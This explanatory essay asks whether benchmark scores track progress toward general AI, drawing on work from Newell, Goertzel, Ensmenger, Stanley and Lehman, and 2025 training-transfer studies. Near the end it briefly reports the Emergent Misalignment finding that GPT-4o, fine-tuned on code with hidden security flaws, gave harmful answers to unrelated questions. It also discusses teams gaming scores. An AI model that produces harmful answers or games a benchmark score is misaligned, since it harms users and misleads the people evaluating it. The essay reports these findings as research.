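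Mitchell restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Watson supports her argument against this belief. It beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* notes that moving it to insurance or call centres would take significant reprogramming. The article compares this to performing brain surgery on a person facing a new sort of task.

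The field's record also supports her view. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The expert systems of the 1980s impressed people in narrow fields but failed when conditions changed, and funding collapsed.

However, the monkey analogy is persuasive only because we already know that trees don't reach the moon. Nobody knows how far any given program is from general intelligence. The analogy shows that a better score doesn't prove progress toward general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the two are unconnected. Anyone who claims a connection needs a reason, such as evidence that other tasks require the same ability.

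### Why half an AGI might score almost nothing

Researchers have a few plausible tests for finished human-level AGI, such as a robot earning a university degree the way a human student does, but no convincing test for partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, write that when someone proposes a test, such as Wozniak's coffee test or learning an arbitrary video game, some researchers usually think it captures the core problem and others think a narrow program could pass it. The only way to find out who is right is for many people to try hard to pass the test for a long time.

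Their explanation starts from "cognitive synergy", the idea that the parts of a mind do little unless they work together. If human-level AGI needed ten components, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might do hardly anything. They stress that this is a simplification and that there are probably many possible sets of components.

In an invented formula with similar behaviour, a system's performance is the product of the quality of its ten components, each between 0 and 1. A team that had brought every component halfway, to 0.5, would still have very low performance, about 0.001 (0.5^10). Performance would be about 0.11 if every component reached 0.8, and about 0.35 at 0.9.

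Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger assumption, that for any single task someone can build a much simpler program that beats the unfinished general system. They call the result "tricky cognitive synergy". It could be true because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, which matches their experience with OpenCog, their own AGI project. If they are right, every test of partial progress favours narrow programs, however well it is designed.

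The argument is convenient for anyone whose AGI project has no impressive results, since it implies that the project may still be on the right path. Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have proved nothing and say they would celebrate a good test. But their hypothesis gives an outsider no way to tell a promising project from a dead end. Richard Loosemore, commenting on the post, suggested judging a system by how it had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a developer could fake the learning by building in the skills and having the program reveal them gradually.

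Biology gives some reason to doubt the extreme claim that there are no useful systems on the way to general intelligence. The human brain evolved through a long series of ancestors, all of which had to find food and avoid predators. A mouse's brain is simpler than a human's but fully functional. Evolution therefore reached general intelligence through useful intermediate systems, although engineers may be taking a different route.

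Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives another reason to doubt that anyone can measure the remaining distance. He thinks general intelligence requires discoveries that nobody has made yet. Progress could stall until someone makes one, and the remaining step might then be small. Some innovations that look like progress may also turn out to be dead ends. If he is right, neither rising nor flat scores are much use for forecasting.

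Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, go further and predict that early AGI systems will do "very poorly" on existing narrow benchmarks. They also describe a "Narrow AI trap", in which a team under pressure for results uses its own ingenuity to raise a score instead of building a system that can solve problems for itself. The trap is real, and it is close to Chollet's point that developers can raise a system's skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. The prediction is harder to use, because Voss's company is developing a different kind of system from the language models that lead most benchmarks, and because most systems with low scores are weak, so a low score can't count in a system's favour.

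### One hard task or many small ones?

If success on small tests doesn't lead to general intelligence, researchers could set a bigger test. Newell (1973) suggested this for experimental psychology in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*. He listed 59 phenomena that his colleagues were studying and 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether people have one memory system or two. He thought the experiments were excellent, but the questions were never settled, and he doubted that another 300 similar papers would add up to a science of the mind.

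Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental tasks themselves. They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it, so that the results of every experiment had to fit together. Or they could keep their small tasks and build a single program that performed each one from its instructions. He exempted AI research from his complaint because new programs did everything their predecessors did and more.

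A complex task is harder to pass with a collection of tricks, but it may still not require the abilities it is meant to test. Newell's example was chess, which he expected to involve planning and learning, but programmers later found a way to play it extremely well with very little of either.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, by Goertzel and eleven other researchers, favors a set of milestones and proposes seven scenarios: learning to play many video games, attending a preschool, working through a primary-school reading course, understanding stories and scenes, joining a school class as a virtual student, passing the coffee test and, at the far end, passing Nilsson's employment test. The paper arranges the scenarios on a map based on theories of how children develop, and leaves open which route to take.

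Each scenario calls for several abilities at once. In the reading course, for example, the system has to connect pictures with words, follow a plot and notice when a writer is unfair or misinformed. The group also foresaw that a long list of tasks invites a "big switch statement", a program that recognises which task it has been given and passes it to one specialised for it. It therefore recommended a few dozen related tasks in a setting that is not fixed in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one.

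A machine's success at an advanced skill doesn't imply success at more basic ones, as it usually does in people. An adult who can do calculus can nearly always count, because people learn to count first. But GPT-6 Astra beat people at mathematics problems with pictures and lost to them at counting objects, a preschool skill.

### Racing fruit flies

Even if a benchmark score doesn't measure progress toward general intelligence, the work behind it may produce a useful method. Geneticists study fruit flies because much of what they learn holds for other animals. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) used the same comparison to argue that psychology needed standard tasks.

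In 1958 Simon and Newell insisted that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, as people do, but programmers soon settled on a method called minimax because it won games (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*).

Minimax assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A could lead to positions worth +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and move B to positions worth +2 or +1. The program chooses B, because B's worst outcome is +1 and A's is −3. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but a typical game has more than 10^130 possible lines. A real program therefore stops after a few moves and uses a formula to judge the position.

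Each faster computer could look a little further ahead, and chess ratings and tournaments made every gain visible. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips to examine 200 million positions a second. According to research Ensmenger cites, human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognising patterns.

Ensmenger concludes that the search method drew researchers away from more general ideas and yielded little theory. Computers got much better at chess, Ensmenger writes, "but increasingly no one much cared." John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", compared the outcome to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies. There would be some science, he wrote, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

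### ImageNet and Go

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, could only label photographs, so it was no more a general intelligence than Deep Blue was. But unlike Deep Blue's, its method spread to other problems. Mitchell credits deep neural networks with all the major advances of the following decade, including speech recognition, machine translation, chatbots and protein folding, AlphaFold's field.

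Mitchell notes that deep networks had existed since the 1970s, long before the ImageNet contest, but became practical only with huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training techniques. ImageNet supplied the data and a public comparison that was hard to dispute.

Go allows so many moves that searching ahead works poorly without good judgement about which ones to consider. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, used deep networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. The Computer History Museum presents the victory as an example of the rise of deep learning.

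AlphaGo could play only Go, but its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, with a separate training run for each. DeepMind later adapted the method for AlphaProof, a program that learned to write proofs in Lean.

Chess produced so little and Go so much mainly because the programs got their knowledge in different ways. Deep Blue's engineers had put most of its chess knowledge into its formulas and chips, so a new problem meant starting again. A neural network gets its knowledge from examples, so researchers can keep the training method and change the examples. The choice of game can't explain the difference, because AlphaZero learned chess too, and Ensmenger also blames minimax rather than the game. Computing power can't explain it either, since both approaches improved with faster machines.

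A test score doesn't show how a problem was solved. Roitblat illustrates this with a puzzle in which two opposite corners, both red, are cut off a chequered board, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one red square and one black one, while the board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no arrangement can work. Both methods give the right answer, but on a larger board the computer has to start its search again, while the colour argument still works immediately.

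It is more useful to ask how much of a system its makers would have to rebuild before the method worked on another task than to ask how high it scored. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats the need for such rebuilding as the mark of narrow AI. But this is easier to judge in hindsight. In 2011, few computer vision researchers were betting on deep neural networks, which later worked on many other tasks.

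### When a measure of closeness misleads

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think this kind of surprise is normal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps toward an ambitious goal rarely resemble it. The vacuum tube was essential to early electronic computers, but its inventors were not trying to build a computer. Someone trying to build a computer in the 1850s who pursued only the ideas that seemed to bring it closer would probably have ignored the research that led to the vacuum tube.

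They had tested the idea in a simulation. A robot had to find its way out of a maze in which some dead ends lay close to the exit. One program bred controllers for the robot by keeping those that brought it nearest the exit, and another kept those that brought it somewhere new, however far from the exit. In the harder of two mazes, the program that rewarded closeness succeeded in three of 40 runs, and the one that rewarded novelty in 39. Rewarding closeness led robots into the dead ends, because the way out required them to move away from the exit first.

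A benchmark for AGI could mislead in the same way if researchers drop every idea that lowers the score. Neural networks were unpopular for years before they won anything important. Searching for novelty instead eventually leads to the exit of a maze, because a maze has only so many places to finish. The space of possible AI systems has no such limit, so someone who looked only for new kinds of program might never find a good one.

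ImageNet also seems to be a counterexample to Stanley and Lehman's argument, because researchers adopted the winning method for its low error rate. But Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest goals, and the contest's goal of labeling photographs was within reach. Its wider benefits were a by-product. Their argument is strongest against a single test presented as a measure of the distance to AGI, and much weaker against a test that is only meant to improve one useful skill.

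### Does training on one task improve others?

So far the question has been whether researchers can reuse a method. A system might also carry over what it has learned, so that practice at mathematics or chess makes it better at law. Several groups tested this in 2025 by further training language models in one narrow area and rewarding each success.

In *Logic-RL*, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. The model's score then rose by 125% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, and it is easier to double a low score than a high one.

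In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues trained a small model by having it play against itself at Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards. The model improved by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning, although this training contained no mathematics problems.

These results look like transfer, but the models had already read a great deal of mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model with rewards given at random rather than for correct answers. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something the model already had. Other families of models did not show the same gain. The poker player may similarly have learned to use its existing knowledge more carefully, for example by working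 through the possible cases one at a time.

The way a model trains also matters. Maggie Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved in other domains. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned from rewards also did well on other kinds of tasks, while copies that learned by imitating written solutions often lost abilities they already had. Two models with the same mathematics score could therefore differ greatly in other domains.

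Narrow training can spread harmful behavior as well as ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming.

The evidence for the strongest models of 2026 is indirect, because companies train them in many areas at once and rarely say what each area contributed. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, yet none of the papers it wrote for the national-laboratory scientists met all their conditions. Its mathematical training may have helped in other areas, but it did not make the model a reliable researcher. The protein-folding research that The Economist reported in October 2026 points the other way, but it is preliminary.

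### What broad language models change

*Generative AI vs. AGI* observes that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. Now the same language model can draft a contract and then fix a program without being reprogrammed, which is close to the single program that Newell wanted.

These models also came from an objective that looks narrow, predicting the next word of a text. A program that predicts text well can compress it, because it needs only about −log₂(p) bits to store a word to which it gave probability p. A word it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word it gave 1/1,024 takes ten.

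A reader of Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post asked whether the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, would be a good measure of progress toward AGI. Goertzel doubted it. He thought that people could make moderate progress by adjusting existing compressors, that dramatic progress was extremely hard, and that there might be nothing in between. He was right about the contest, which specialised compressors have won. But text prediction, which is closely related to compression, produced a long series of models, each more broadly capable than the last, once it was done with far more text and computing power.

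The hypothesis of tricky cognitive synergy implies that narrow programs should beat an unfinished general system on any test. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games fit this prediction poorly, because the leading general-purpose models did better than the contest winner. Results on some visual tasks do fit it, since specialist programs beat Astra at locating joints and identifying cells.

A defender of the theory could reply that language models are not unfinished general intelligences, so their scores are irrelevant. Voss and Jovanović would probably agree, because they think such models are extremely unlikely to become AGI with minor changes. This reply answers the objection, but it leaves the theory untestable until someone builds AGI in another way.

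Roitblat objects that people still do the hard part, choosing the problem, the training data and the design of the network, while the machine does little more than adjust numbers. The ASI-Bench results partly support him, since agents did much worse without a full procedure to follow. But he also argued that current models could report only insights that people had already found and written about, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems.

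None of this settles whether a language model has one broad ability or thousands of separate skills learned from text on every subject. Developers could investigate by adding a working long-term memory to a model that lacks one, such as GPT-5, and changing nothing else. If abilities depend on one another, as Goertzel and Wigmore believe, the model's scores should also rise on tasks that don't directly test memory, such as long research projects. If its abilities are largely separate, only its memory scores should improve much.
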